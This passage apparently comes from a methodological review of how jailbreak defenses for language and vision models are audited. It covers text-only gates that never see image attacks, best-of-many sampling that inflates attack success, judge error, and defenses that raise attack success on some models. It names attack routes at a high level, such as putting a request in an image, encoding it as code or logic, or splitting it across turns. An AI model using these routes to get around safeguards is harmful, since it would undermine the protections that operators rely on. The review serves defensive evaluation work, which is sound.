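Both text-only gates stopped working entirely when the request moved into an image, while the gate that reads images was unaffected.

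The attack success rates barely show that WildGuard's protection did not carry over from text to images. WildGuard blocked nothing on the image surface, yet attack success was 2 points lower with it, close to the 3-point drop on text. Those 2 points can only be chance variation in the model's answers or the judge's labels. The model refused most of the requests by itself, which left little room for any gate to show an effect.

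On Pixtral 12B, 60 percent of the image attacks succeeded without a gate. With the two text-only gates, 59 and 61 percent succeeded, and with GuardReasoner-VL, 2 percent did.

A gate that blocks no harmful image requests may be bad at judging images, or it may never receive them. Harmless requests help to tell these apart. The two text-only gates also passed all 200 harmless image requests, so they gave the same verdict on all 300 inputs. This happened because the testing code removes the image before it calls the gate, and the gates received the same placeholder sentence every time. If the gates had blocked that sentence, they would have blocked all 300 inputs, and a test with only harmful requests would have shown perfect detection.

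An operator can often improve an inaccurate gate by adjusting its threshold or training it on more examples, but neither helps a gate that never receives the input. The operator has to give the gate access to that input, for example by using one that reads images. In this test, GuardReasoner-VL separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well on both surfaces, though it blocked many harmless ones on both.

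A defense can also have no effect on text-only attacks. ECSO, a defense for models that read images, describes the image in words and uses the description to reconsider the model's first answer. If there is no image, it returns the first answer unchanged. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, its 100 responses to one set of text-only attacks were identical to the undefended model's. An operator who knew only ECSO's results on images might expect it to protect against text attacks too.

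The image test used plainly printed words, so GuardReasoner-VL's 99 blocks don't show how it would handle a photograph whose harmful meaning is not written out.

### The same surface with other attacks

A defense's results can also differ between two tests of the same attack surface. Pratap and colleagues contrast the 12.11 percent recall of the conversation monitor they tested with the 93 percent defense success rate its designers reported on their own benchmark. Both tests used conversations that split a harmful request into pieces.

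The two percentages don't necessarily measure the same thing. The audit's 6,000 conversations yield several figures that someone could reasonably call a success rate.

| Measure | Result in the audit |
|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks that the monitor flagged | 12.1% |
| All attack conversations that the monitor flagged | 13.8% |
| Attacks that failed | 57.9% |
| Attacks that failed or that the monitor flagged | 63.0% |

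The gap ranges from 30 to 81 points, depending on which of these is closest to the designers' measure. The auditors also added their own stopping rule to the monitor, and a keyword scorer rated half of their conversations. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the individual steps in the benchmark's conversations looked more suspicious than those in public role-plays. That is plausible, but testing it would require running the designers' version of the monitor on both collections and scoring the results the same way.

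The evidence is clearer that the choice of attacks matters. Song and colleagues ran five collections of multi-turn attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, with one attempt per attack and no added defense. With Llama Guard as the judge, success rates ranged from 1.9 to 74.8 percent. Changing the prompts without changing the surface can therefore produce a jump nearly as large as DeepSeek's. Part of the range comes from the judge, since success rates for the same five collections ranged from 55.2 to 80.4 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

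A defense's effect can vary just as much. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested Semantic Smoothing against text attacks that encoded harmful requests as programming exercises or in formal logic.

| Model | Programming, undefended → defended | Formal logic, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 57% → 2% | 39% → 30% |
| Pixtral 12B | 60% → 2% | 51% → 47% |

The defense lowered attack success by 55 and 58 points against the programming version, but by only 9 and 4 points against the formal-logic version. An auditor who tested only one encoding would have judged the defense excellent or nearly useless, depending on which one they used. Either judgment would have been based on a correct result for single text messages on the same two models.

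### From one model to another

A gate that reads only the prompt has the same block rate whichever model it protects, but its effect on attack success depends on the model. In the image test, GuardReasoner-VL lowered attack success by 6 points on Qwen3-VL and by 58 points on Pixtral.

Defenses that work through the model's own behavior need a separate test on each model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied one such defense across 82 models from 24 providers. The defense puts an example of one attack and its refusal before every prompt. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 examples and kept the one that let the fewest attacks succeed. They then applied the chosen examples to other models.

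They expected an example to work better on models that behave alike. To measure this, they sent the same questions to every model and converted the answers into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The distance between models a and b over m questions is

distance(a, b) = √( (1/m) · Σ ‖μ_a,j − μ_b,j‖² ), summed over the questions j

where μ_a,j is the average vector of model a's answers to question j. When Helm and colleagues grouped pairs of models into ten bands by distance, the average benefit of a borrowed example fell as distance grew, with a rank correlation of −0.88 or −0.82 depending on the judge. These correlations describe averages over many pairs, so the benefit for any single pair is less predictable than they suggest.

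Choosing the example by distance helped only a little. Under a judge that counts almost any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, an example borrowed from the nearest model lowered attack success by 32.7 points across 30 models, compared with 28.6 for one from a model by the same provider. With a language model as the judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Under the phrase-based judge, a randomly chosen example did about as well as one optimized on a random other model. Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the model any refusal at all.

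That would also explain why the models answered fewer harmless requests. When Helm and colleagues gave the models their own best examples, the share of 100 harmless requests they answered fell from 73 to 41 percent according to one judge and from 68 to 47 percent according to the other. On attacks not used to choose the examples, harmful answers fell by about as much as harmless ones. The examples may therefore carry over between models mostly by making them more likely to refuse. The attacks were also unusual, because each was the last message of a multi-turn attack, sent without the conversation it was written for.

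The same model can be much easier to jailbreak under one system prompt (the standing instructions an operator sets) than under another. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 system prompts and no defense, and the attack success rate ranged from 22.1 to 79.6 percent. An operator who rewrites the system prompt after an audit may therefore need to test the defense again.

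## Judges and sampling: when two success rates can be compared

An auditor can find out whether a defense helps by subtracting one attack success rate from another. The difference is meaningful only if both rates measure the same thing, and published rates often don't. One study may try each request once, while another tries it several hundred times and counts the request as a success if any attempt works. Even when the number of attempts is the same, the judge may make more mistakes on one set of responses than on the other.

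### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw an analogy with clinical trials in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40 percent on the standard one. These numbers describe the people in the trial. To call the new treatment superior, a researcher has to infer survival rates for a wider population and argue that three-year survival is a good measure of superiority. If the researcher had counted two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, a larger trial would not make the comparison valid.

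An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of an underlying probability. In the account by Chouldechova and colleagues, a threat model with three parts defines that probability:

- The success criterion specifies which responses count as undesirable for a given request. It is an ideal verdict, such as an expert would reach by applying a written policy.
- The goal distribution specifies which harmful requests attackers make, and how often.
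- The conditions specify the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

Testers must also choose an aggregation rule, which turns several attempts at a request into one result. In practice, they use a judge to approximate the success criterion and a list of prompts to approximate the goal distribution.

Comparing two success rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim. Measurement validity means that each measured rate accurately estimates its own probability. In a defense audit, coherence requires both arms to have the same criterion, goals, conditions and aggregation, with only the defense removed from one. Comparing single messages without a defense to four-turn conversations with a monitor is not coherent, because the number of turns also differs.

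The list of prompts can undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. An audit that used the allowed prompts as attacks would penalize a defense for correctly letting them through.

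Using the same procedure in both arms is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French to measure the same thing in both languages.

### One attempt or the best of many

One comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined reported 89 percent success for a new attack and 31 percent for GCG on the same model. The new attack collected 392 responses per request, under 49 sampling settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. GCG collected only one. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

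Successes accumulate over repeated attempts, as false alarms do over repeated checks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 3 percent per attempt, that chance is about 95 percent over 100 attempts. But a measured success rate of 3 percent is an average over requests, which does not determine the success rate over repeated attempts.

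| How the 3 percent arises among 100 requests | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 requests always succeed, 97 never do | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 30 requests succeed one time in ten, 70 never do | 3% | 20% | 30% |
| Every request succeeds 3 percent of the time | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect with the 100 harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct collection. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20 percent for all but the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

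The same thing could happen with a transforming defense, because it adds randomness to each prompt. Suppose a model without the defense always answers 20 of 100 attacks and never answers the rest, while with the defense it answers each attack one time in five. The single-attempt rate is 20 percent with and without the defense, but the best-of-49 rate rises from 20 to nearly 100 percent. An auditor who measured only single attempts would miss this severe regression. The two rates apply to different attackers, one who tries each attack once and one who tries it up to 49 times, so an audit of a randomized defense should report both. An attempt here means one answer that the user sees, so the ten altered copies inside SmoothLLM count as one attempt.

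Repeating undisguised requests also provides a baseline for elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 such requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with highly random sampling. The judge counted at least one response as harmful for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 percent on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The 83 percent may also be too high, because highly random sampling often produces incoherent text, which a judge occasionally mislabels as harmful, and 50 attempts per request make at least one such error more likely.

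Papers name these measures inconsistently. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds, which is the union described in the discussion of completeness. Others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. A reader has to check how each paper calculated its figure before comparing figures from two papers.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

Let p be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. On average, the test will then report

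observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same with and without the defense, the observed difference in success rates equals the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 2 percent, the observed difference would be 88 percent of the true difference and have the same sign.

A defense can change the judge's error rates by changing the style of the responses. For example, a defense that scrambles prompts might not change the true success rate but might garble some of the model's answers, leading the judge to mistake more harmless answers for harmful ones.

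| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defense | 10% | 90% | 2% | 9.0% + 1.8% = 10.8% |
| With the defense | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9.0% + 9.0% = 18.0% |

The audit would report that the defense raised the attack success rate by 7.2 percentage points. With 1,000 attacks in each arm, this false increase would pass a significance test, because such tests account for chance but not for a biased judge.

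The numbers are invented, but researchers have documented the mechanism. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judge flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out. They also cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harm. Judges also differ in how often they raise false alarms. When Song and colleagues compared two judges with human labels, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT judge made this mistake much less often but agreed less with the human labels overall.

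Two measured success rates may not be comparable even when the judge has the same overall accuracy on both systems. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed on each system and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46 percent and 60 percent. The judge has a TPR of 76 percent and an FPR of 16 percent on the first system, and a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 30 percent on the second.

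A judge that wrongly flags safe responses can make a defense look more effective than it is. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defense for models that take audio input, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of 186 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 were refusals followed by harmless text on the same topic, such as an explanation of the danger. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds and that it has, if anything, underestimated the improvement. The second conclusion holds only if the defense doesn't reduce the judge's false alarms. A defense that only made refusals shorter could remove many of them, and the model would appear safer without having changed what it refuses.

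### How accurate automated judges are

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the responses it labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses, each labeled by three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to label responses to a widely used collection of harmful requests. The others were small general-purpose models given a short instruction to act as judges. The success rates in the last column follow from Gao's published precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) and recall (the TPR).

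| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same responses would therefore yield success rates from 3 to 53 percent. The low figures come from small models with an instruction that Gao did not tune, so they are probably not typical of the larger models that many studies use. The responses also came from the HarmBench classifier's own validation set, which may favor that classifier.

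*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported much worse judge performance, based on 6,642 human labels. Four safety judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On undisguised requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time. But people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to classify, so the results describe difficult cases rather than the full range of responses in an audit.

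The study also measured how often that first judge was wrong, but the paper reports the figures inconsistently. It lists 1,437 responses (78 percent) as harmful and 5,205 (22 percent) as harmless, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It also reports that labels for more harmful responses were rarer, which suggests that only about 22 percent of the flagged responses were harmful.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports a blind human audit of 500 responses. The audit found that 14 percent of the successes flagged by the safety classifier Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier.

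None of these figures measures how judges perform on the output of a defended pipeline. *A Coin Flip for Safety* names this as a limitation and mentions a defense that trains models to produce meaningless text when they encounter unsafe content. An auditor would need the judge's error rates on such text.

### Correcting for judge error

If an auditor knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for p gives the true success rate:

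p = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a human-labeled sample. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Rogan and Gladen published the same formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In the false regression above, the formula gives (10.8 − 2) ÷ 88 = 10 percent without the defense and (18 − 10) ÷ 80 = 10 percent with it.

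If an auditor labels only undefended responses to save effort and uses the judge's error rates on them for both arms, the corrected rate with the defense becomes (18 − 2) ÷ 88, or 18.2 percent, and the false regression grows from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that errors from a shared calibration scale with 1 ÷ (TPR − FPR). This factor is close to 1 for a good judge, but it more than triples the error when TPR − FPR is 0.3.

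Fiedler also tested this problem on real data, comparing two models' answers to exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In one case, a comparison corrected with a shared calibration favored the wrong model with high confidence. The judges graded correctness rather than harm, but the arithmetic is the same. Each arm of a defense audit therefore needs its own labeled sample, at least until the auditor has shown that the judge's error rates don't differ between arms.

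Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. If the auditor measures precision separately in each arm of the example, it is 83 percent without the defense and 50 percent with it, so both corrected rates are 9 percent. The two rates are correctly equal, but each is one point too low because the method ignores harmful responses that the judge missed.

Precision from another dataset is much less useful because it depends on the share of responses that are harmful. Gao's figures imply an FPR of about 16 percent for the HarmBench classifier. If 5 percent of attacks truly succeeded, a judge with those error rates would count 20 percent as successes, and multiplying by Gao's precision of 83.5 percent would lower this only to 17 percent. The FPR would probably be lower in an audit where most responses are plain refusals, which is another reason to measure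 it there.

### What human checks can establish

A human check is most useful if the reviewers don't know what result to expect. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which presents a guard for models that read images, two people independently reviewed 150 responses from guarded and unguarded systems without knowing which system had produced a response, what the guard had done or how the judge had labeled it. This prevents them from being more lenient with the defended system. But 150 responses across three benchmarks are too few to detect a change like the one in the example above, because reliably distinguishing an FPR of 2 percent from one of 10 percent takes about 140 harmless responses from each arm.

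The reviewers also have to check responses that the judge did not flag. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses. Reviewers check 50 of the flagged responses and find 40 harmful, then check 50 of the 900 unflagged responses and find 1 harmful. The estimated total is 80 harmful flagged responses plus 18 harmful unflagged ones, or 98. With no harmful responses in the unflagged sample, the estimate would be 80, and with two it would be 116. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the unflagged responses.

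Human labels still depend on the success criterion. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful, along with instructions that would not work in practice if the model showed an intent to comply. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two raters label 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous, and only 132 had a clear label after the raters settled their disagreements. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so this proportion is not typical. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. The other 108 cannot be used to score a judge until someone decides whether partial compliance counts as success.

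### What a second judge can establish

Re-scoring the same responses with other judges is cheaper than human review and can show that a finding depends on the choice of judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24 percent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 percent, reversing the order. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, the main judge's ranking of models by harmfulness had a correlation of 0.776 with the ranking based on the average of five judges. A conclusion about a small difference between two models could therefore change with the judge.

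A difference that keeps its direction under several judges is less likely to be one judge's quirk, but it could still come from an error they all make. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. It also measured the remaining judge's accuracy on responses that all the others had misclassified. If the judges' errors were independent, this accuracy would have stayed near its usual level, just above 50 percent, but it fell as low as 17 percent. A majority vote among judges would repeat such shared errors, and only human labels can reveal them.

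### When judge and defense share a classifier

Shared errors distort the success rate most when the judge resembles the defense. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks produce harmful responses, and an output filter catches 28 of them. If the auditor uses the same classifier as the judge, it will miss the same 12 responses that the filter missed. The measured success rate will be 0 percent, when the true rate is 12 percent. A filter that caught only 5 of the 40 would also score 0 percent if it were used as its own judge.

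Some defenses contain a judge even though they don't look like filters. SmoothLLM's vote, for example, relies on labels from a jailbreak classifier, as Pratap and colleagues note. If the audit uses the same classifier as its judge, any answer that wins the vote as "safe" will also count as safe in the results.

The overlap is weaker for a gate that reads only prompts, because the judge also reads the response. The overlap can still matter if the gate and judge learned from similar data, and different product names don't guarantee independence. According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Meta trained Llama Guard 4 partly on the data for earlier Llama Guard models, and NVIDIA built a safety guard on Meta's Llama 3.1. An auditor who tests one Llama Guard version with another as the judge should expect them to make some of the same mistakes.

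A judge may also favor or penalize text from its own model family. In *FUSE*, GPT-4o-mini gave outputs from GPT models harm scores 7.9 points above the average of the other judges. This could bias an audit of a defense that has a GPT model rewrite the answers, since only the defended arm would contain GPT text.

Auditors can make some counts without a judge. *0%, 45%, or 99%* identified blocked prompts by an exact match with the gate's fixed refusal text. It used a judge to identify model refusals, and running that judge again gave results within one point of the original. This shows only that the judge is consistent, since a biased judge can repeat its mistakes.

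## Effects relative to a baseline: when a defense makes things worse

The effect of a defense in one cell is the difference between two attack success rates:

effect = ASR with the defense − ASR without the defense

The effect of a defense is the attack success rate with the defense minus the rate without it, where only the defense may differ between the two tests. A negative effect means that fewer attacks succeeded with the defense in place. (The comparison of attack surfaces subtracted in the opposite order, so protection counted as positive there.) A regression is a rise in attack success that the defense causes. The two rates alone show only that attack success differed, so an auditor still has to find out whether the defense caused the difference.

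An average over several models can hide effects in opposite directions. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, Self-Denoised Smoothing lowered mean attack success by 2.67 points, the best mean result of the five single-turn defenses. Attack success fell from 56 to 28 percent on Granite but rose from 24 to 36 percent on Phi-4, and it stayed at zero on the other four models. If both changes are real, the defense halves the risk for Granite users and raises it by half for Phi-4 users.

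The table gives the effect in every single-turn cell, in percentage points.

| | Gemma 4 | DeepSeek-r1 | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | OLMo-3.1 | Qwen 3.6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with no defense | 0% | 0% | 24% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 0 | +4 | +14 | −7 | 0 | 0 | +1.8 |
| Erase-and-Check | +4 | +11 | −4 | −13 | +1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 0 | 0 | +12 | −28 | 0 | 0 | −2.7 |
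| Semantic Smoothing | 0 | +1.5 | +8 | +6.5 | 0 | 0 | +2.7 |
| Perplexity Filtering | +5 | +1.2 | −13 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1.8 |

Eleven of the 30 cells are above their baseline, including at least one for every defense. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defenses can be "net harmful", citing the largest increase, 14 points on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM.

The count of 11 rises depends partly on the models' attack success without a defense. Four models refused every attack at baseline, so their attack success could only stay level or rise. These models account for 20 cells and seven of the 11 rises. In the ten cells for Phi-4 and Granite, where attack success could move either way, it fell in six and rose in four.

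### The rise on Phi-4

SmoothLLM changes random characters in ten copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. With this defense, successful jailbreaks on Phi-4 rose from 24 to 38 out of 100. Pratap and colleagues propose a mechanism for this increase.

1. Changing a few characters leaves the meaning of a role-play intact, so the attack still works.
2. The changes do roughen the surface of the text, and the model learned to refuse on cleaner text.
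3. A model with strong safety training refuses anyway, but one that was close to complying now complies.

If this is right, changing more characters should widen the gap on borderline models. An auditor could test that by running Phi-4 with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the characters changed. Enough noise makes any prompt unreadable, so the gap will stop widening at some point. The auditor should specify in advance the range where it is expected to widen and which models count as borderline. Granite complied with 56 of 100 attacks, so its refusals are not firm, yet its attack success fell by 7 points under SmoothLLM.

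The run with 0 percent of characters changed is the most informative, because a vote can raise attack success even when the prompt is unchanged. Suppose 32 of the 100 prompts jailbreak Phi-4 three times out of four, and the rest never do. On average, one answer per prompt gives 24 jailbreaks, while a vote over ten answers gives 29.5 if a tie counts as safe. Some of the 14 points could therefore come from the vote rather than from the changed characters.

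Character noise doesn't always raise attack success. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to learn where in a prompt to insert punctuation, then tested the result on 33 open-weight models and 22 types of attack. They scored each response from 0 (no answer) to 10 (a complete answer to the harmful request), and the most common score fell from 10 to 2. Some of that drop may come from models that no longer understood the prompt, since an empty response scores 0. But the quality score for answers to short harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35, so most prompts probably stayed readable.

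These aggregate figures don't show whether any single model got worse. Neither does another headline result, that AlcaTRAz had the best combined score for security and usefulness in 73.4 percent of model-attack combinations, because the best of several defenses could still be worse than no defense.

### Five rises that a gate cannot cause

Five of the 11 increases in attack success occurred under Erase-and-Check and Perplexity Filtering. Both defenses are gates, which never change the prompts they pass, so a working one can only lower attack success or leave it unchanged.

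An auditor who finds such a rise should first check which text the model answered. Pratap and colleagues describe how Erase-and-Check shortened each prompt and ran the filter, but they don't state whether the models then received the original prompt or a shortened one. If they received shortened prompts, the defense was changing the model's input instead of only deciding whether to pass it on, and it could really have caused the rises. The cut might, for example, have removed a closing passage that would have led the model to refuse. This is unlikely, because the total was 79 jailbreaks at all three erasure depths.

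If the models did answer the original prompts, the remaining explanations are chance variation in the answers, errors by the judge, and some other difference in how the auditors ran the two arms. Under Perplexity Filtering, DeepSeek's rate of 1.2 percent corresponds to 6 jailbreaks in 500 records, with one record per prompt at each of five thresholds. The detector flagged nothing at any threshold, so if each prompt had one answer and one label, the number of jailbreaks would be a multiple of five. Since it is 6, the outcome of at least one prompt changed between thresholds for a reason other than a detection.

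Chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's 11-point rise under Erase-and-Check. If attacks were equally likely to succeed in both arms, all 11 jailbreaks would occur in the same arm less than once in a thousand tests. A difference in setup or judging seems more likely. For example, DeepSeek-r1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the judge's input included that reasoning in one arm but not the other, its labels could differ even when the answers were the same. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but someone with access to the 11 responses could check quickly by reading them.

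### Thirty comparisons

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the defense had no effect. Researchers often call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With 30 independent comparisons and no real effects, there would be a 79 percent chance of at least one significant result. The risk in this audit is lower because so many cells are zero, but the ten cells on Phi-4 and Granite alone would give a 40 percent chance.

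The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 30 cells, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0017. The table applies this correction to every effect of 10 points or more, using the test that Pratap and colleagues chose.

| Cell | Attack success | p-value | Below 0.0017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, Self-Denoised Smoothing | 56% → 28% | 0.00006 | yes |
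| DeepSeek, Erase-and-Check | 0% → 11% | 0.0006 | yes |
| Phi-4, Perplexity Filtering | 24% → 11% | 0.016 | no |
| Phi-4, SmoothLLM | 24% → 38% | 0.032 | no |
| Phi-4, Self-Denoised Smoothing | 24% → 36% | 0.064 | no |
| Granite, Erase-and-Check | 56% → 43% | 0.066 | no |

The 14-point rise is not statistically significant after the correction. Pratap and colleagues say they made no adjustment, and they present the count of 11 as descriptive. But they call the rise statistically significant, and they singled it out because it was the largest in the table. The largest of many noisy results tends to exceed the true effect, so a second run would probably show a smaller rise.

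Only the fall on Granite and DeepSeek's rise under Erase-and-Check remain statistically significant. The defense seems to have helped on Granite, but it could not have caused DeepSeek's rise if it worked as a gate. A low p-value is evidence that the two arms differ by more than chance, but something other than the defense may have caused the difference.

### Attacks newly stopped and newly let through

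Both arms used the same prompts, so an auditor can compare the outcomes attack by attack. The test behind these p-values instead treats the arms as unrelated groups of prompts.

| | Jailbreak with the defense | No jailbreak with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak without the defense | no change | newly stopped |
| No jailbreak without the defense | newly let through | no change |

The effect is the number of attacks newly let through minus the number newly stopped, divided by the total number of attacks. Very different tables can give the same effect. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's total by 14, but it could have done this by newly letting through 14 attacks and stopping none, or by letting through 34 and stopping 20.

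McNemar's test uses only the attacks whose outcome changed. If the defense had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that the tosses split at least as unevenly as the data. With n changed attacks, of which the larger group contains k, the exact version is

p = 2 × Σ C(n, i) ÷ 2^n, summed from i = k to i = n

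where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attacks out of n. (If the two groups are equal, p is 1.)

| Newly let through | Newly stopped | Net rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 14 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 0.009 |
| 34 | 20 | 14 | 0.08 |

Pratap and colleagues publish only the totals for each model, so readers can't tell which table is closest to the truth. The paired p-value for Phi-4 may well be lower than the published 0.03, since prompts that work once tend to work again. But it would fall below the corrected threshold only if SmoothLLM stopped at most two attacks that had succeeded without it.

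The other two results are better supported. DeepSeek had no jailbreaks without a defense, so all 11 jailbreaks under Erase-and-Check must be new, and 11 against 0 gives a p-value of 0.001. On Granite, 28 jailbreaks remained under Self-Denoised Smoothing. The decrease could fail to meet the corrected significance threshold only if more than 20 of those 28 came from attacks that had failed without the defense, which is unlikely.

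A paired comparison requires a result for the same attack with and without the defense. Under Self-Denoised Smoothing, 43 of the 600 conversations ended in pipeline errors, so an auditor would have to drop those attacks from the baseline too. Semantic Smoothing has 200 conversations per model and the baseline has 100, so the auditor would also need to know which conversations use the same attack.

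Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested Semantic Smoothing against 11 attacks and counted a request as broken if any attack got through. When they raised the number of copies from five to ten, the share of broken requests rose from 81 to 83 percent. In a paired comparison, ten of the 100 requests changed outcome, four for the better and six for the worse, so the rise is consistent with chance (p = 0.75). The mean success rate of the individual attacks fell slightly in the same test, so by that measure the change would have looked like a small improvement.

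### A control that does nothing

McNemar's test accounts for chance, but not for differences in how the auditor ran the two arms. A do-nothing control can reveal both. It sends every prompt through the full pipeline with the defense's active step switched off, so SmoothLLM would make ten copies without changing any characters, and a gate's filter would always return "safe". Any difference from the baseline then comes from something other than the defense's main action.

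*0%, 45%, or 99%* contains such a control, because ECSO does nothing unless the prompt includes an image. On one set of text-only attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate was 69 percent without a defense and 68 percent with ECSO. All 100 responses were the same in both cases, but the judge's verdicts differed on seven of them.

Across five models and two kinds of attack, the inert defense shifted attack success by up to 7 points, with a median of 2. The number of changed verdicts ranged from 0 to 28 out of 100. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28 verdicts changed, 15 in one direction and 13 in the other, for a net shift of only 2 points. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, one shift of 6 points came from seven verdicts changing in one direction and one in the other. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.07 for that shift, which is close to the usual threshold even though the defense was inert.

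These models always picked the most likely next token, which was meant to reduce randomness. Pratap and colleagues ran their models on default settings, which may add more randomness. *0%, 45%, or 99%* puts the drift between collection periods at up to 10 points, so running the baseline months before the defended arm could produce a false effect. Zhang and colleagues ran their full set of tests three times, and individual results moved by as much as 10 points.

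Two of the defenses in the audit by Pratap and colleagues may have acted as accidental controls. The perplexity detector never flagged anything, and Erase-and-Check apparently flagged attacks that the models answered anyway. If neither defense affected the answers, both arms were reruns of the baseline. Erase-and-Check had 79 jailbreaks in 600 conversations and the baseline had 80, yet individual models moved by between −13 and +11 points. Phi-4 fell by 13 points under Perplexity Filtering, almost as much as it rose under SmoothLLM. Taken alone, the rise under SmoothLLM therefore looks much like ordinary variation between runs.

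The other results for Phi-4 give the finding more support.

| Model | No defense, Erase-and-Check, Perplexity Filtering | SmoothLLM, Self-Denoised Smoothing, Semantic Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24%, 20%, 11% | 38%, 36%, 32% |
| Granite | 56%, 43%, 52% | 49%, 28%, 62.5% |

On Phi-4, attacks succeeded more often than at baseline against all three defenses that alter the prompt and take a vote, and less often against both gates. The gates' lower rates make it less likely that an unusually low baseline explains the three increases. On Granite, the two groups of defenses have overlapping attack success rates.

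A regression on Phi-4 from altered prompts and voting is therefore plausible. This pattern is better evidence for it than the p-value of 0.03, but still weak. The pattern was noticed only in looking back over the results, all six figures for each model come from largely the same prompts, and a heuristic in the perplexity arm may have blocked some attacks and lowered that arm's figure. The pattern also can't separate the effect of the altered text from that of the vote.

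### A regression that appeared again on new requests

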